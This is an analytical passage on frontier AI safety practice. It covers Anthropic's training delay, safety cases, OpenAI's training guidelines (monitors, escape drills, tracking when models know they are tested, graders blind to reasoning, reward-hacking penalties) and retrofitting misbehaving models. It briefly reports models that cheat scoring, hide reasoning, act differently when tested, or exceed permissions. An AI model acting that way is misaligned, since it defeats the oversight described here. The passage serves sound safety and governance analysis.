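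The delay probably wouldn't save time overall. Suppose pretraining takes 12 weeks and a serious fault in the data would force Anthropic to repeat it. Waiting six weeks would save time on average only if it cut the chance of such a fault by more than 50 percentage points. A much smaller reduction could still be worthwhile if the fault might otherwise go unnoticed and do harm.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable. The company may still use the model for safety work during that time. The wait gives staff a little time to find a fault before they use the model to help build its successor. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

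Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. It does accept that something moved, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. No evidence could yet show that the delay made a model safer, because Anthropic had not trained the model. Even after training, there will be no November version to compare it with.

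Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic would find out in time, and wishes he had made "a much better safety case".

### Safety cases before training continues

In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, and makers of aircraft and cars have used it since. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) proposes that AI developers should be able to explain in this way why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

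For example, a developer might claim that a training run will not harm outside systems. It would argue that the model has no route to the internet, and that if the model found one, monitors would stop it before it did damage. The evidence for the first part would be a long search for routes by skilled attackers. The evidence for the second would be a set of staged escapes that measured how quickly the monitors reacted. A reviewer could then dispute a specific step, such as whether the attackers were as capable as the model will be at the end of the run.

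In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee, which makes safety arguments harder to write than in aviation or nuclear power.

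Under the guidelines, developers should clean their training data and penalise models that exploit the scoring, so that training does not reward cheating. They should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this would block a run. Automatic graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because the model could learn to leave out whatever lowers its score. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also describes measures for containment, live monitoring and records that nobody can alter.

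OpenAI also wants several senior managers to review each safety case, any of whom could veto the run. The managers responsible for training would be judged on the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alarm in time, the run would pause automatically, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The August arrangement had relied on staff to pause it. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for example to write data or grade answers for another model, so that they can remove its influence.

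By late October, OpenAI said it was using safety cases to decide whether frontier training and testing could go ahead. Mowshowitz was unsure whether the guidelines would be enough even if OpenAI followed them fully, but thought they would be a vast improvement.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out its most important feature, which is that engineers in older industries begin the case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. Under most proposals for AI, developers would instead argue at the point of deployment that tests have not found anything unacceptable. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which engineers trust because of the decisions they made throughout the design, with tests such as simulated bird strikes forming only one part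 of the argument.

They warn that a case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that justifies what the company already wanted to do. Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for AI on similar grounds, arguing that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risk throughout development. They want it to cover early decisions, including whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to follow. Anthropic's promised check on new algorithms concerns a decision of this kind.

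OpenAI's guidelines address part of the criticism, because they apply before release and hold named managers responsible. But they cover only training by reward, not pretraining or deployment. Feakins and colleagues object to an earlier proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case" because decisions at one stage affect the others, and the same objection applies to OpenAI's guidelines. A model might pick up a bad tendency in pretraining and carry it into a reward-training run that has all its safeguards in place.

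The comparison with aircraft engines has a weakness, though. Engineers can cite their design decisions as evidence because they know roughly how those decisions affect the finished engine, while AI developers often don't know how theirs affect the model. For example, Maini and colleagues made the seemingly careful decision to train a model only on safe text, and it became easier to misuse. A safety case for a neural network therefore has to rely more heavily on tests than one for an engine, even if the developer starts writing it on the first day.

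### Repairs to one model, preparation for the next

Whether these measures count as retrofits depends on what already existed when the developer acted.

| Measure | What already existed | What the developer could still shape |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining and monitoring the long-running model | The model, with staff already using it | Its later behaviour and access |
| Isolating and monitoring OpenAI's research | The research systems and many experiments | The training of every later model |
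| More reward training after GPT-6.1 Astra | The pretrained base model | All of the new post-training |
| Changing Anthropic's pretraining data | Earlier models, but not the next one | Everything the next model learns |

The long-running model is the clearest example of a retrofit, and its repair seems to have worked on the failures OpenAI knew about. OpenAI introduced its new research environment too late to help Hugging Face, but in time for every model it trains there from now on. Developers replace their models often, so a repair made after one accident can serve as an early precaution for the next model. Only Anthropic's delay changes what a model learns from the start, and it had not yet resulted in a model.

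If OpenAI had isolated and monitored its experiments from the beginning, it could have avoided the attack and the work of moving experiments that researchers had built without those controls. The cases don't show how much difference an earlier start would have made, because none of the companies tried the same measure both early and late.

The GPT-6.1 Astra base model offers a more direct test. If OpenAI can train it into a model that is honest about its actions and stays within its permissions, in real use as well as in tests, a late correction will have worked on a frontier model. If repeated attempts fail and a newly pretrained model succeeds with similar post-training, that would suggest that the original base model had a fault that post-training could not correct.
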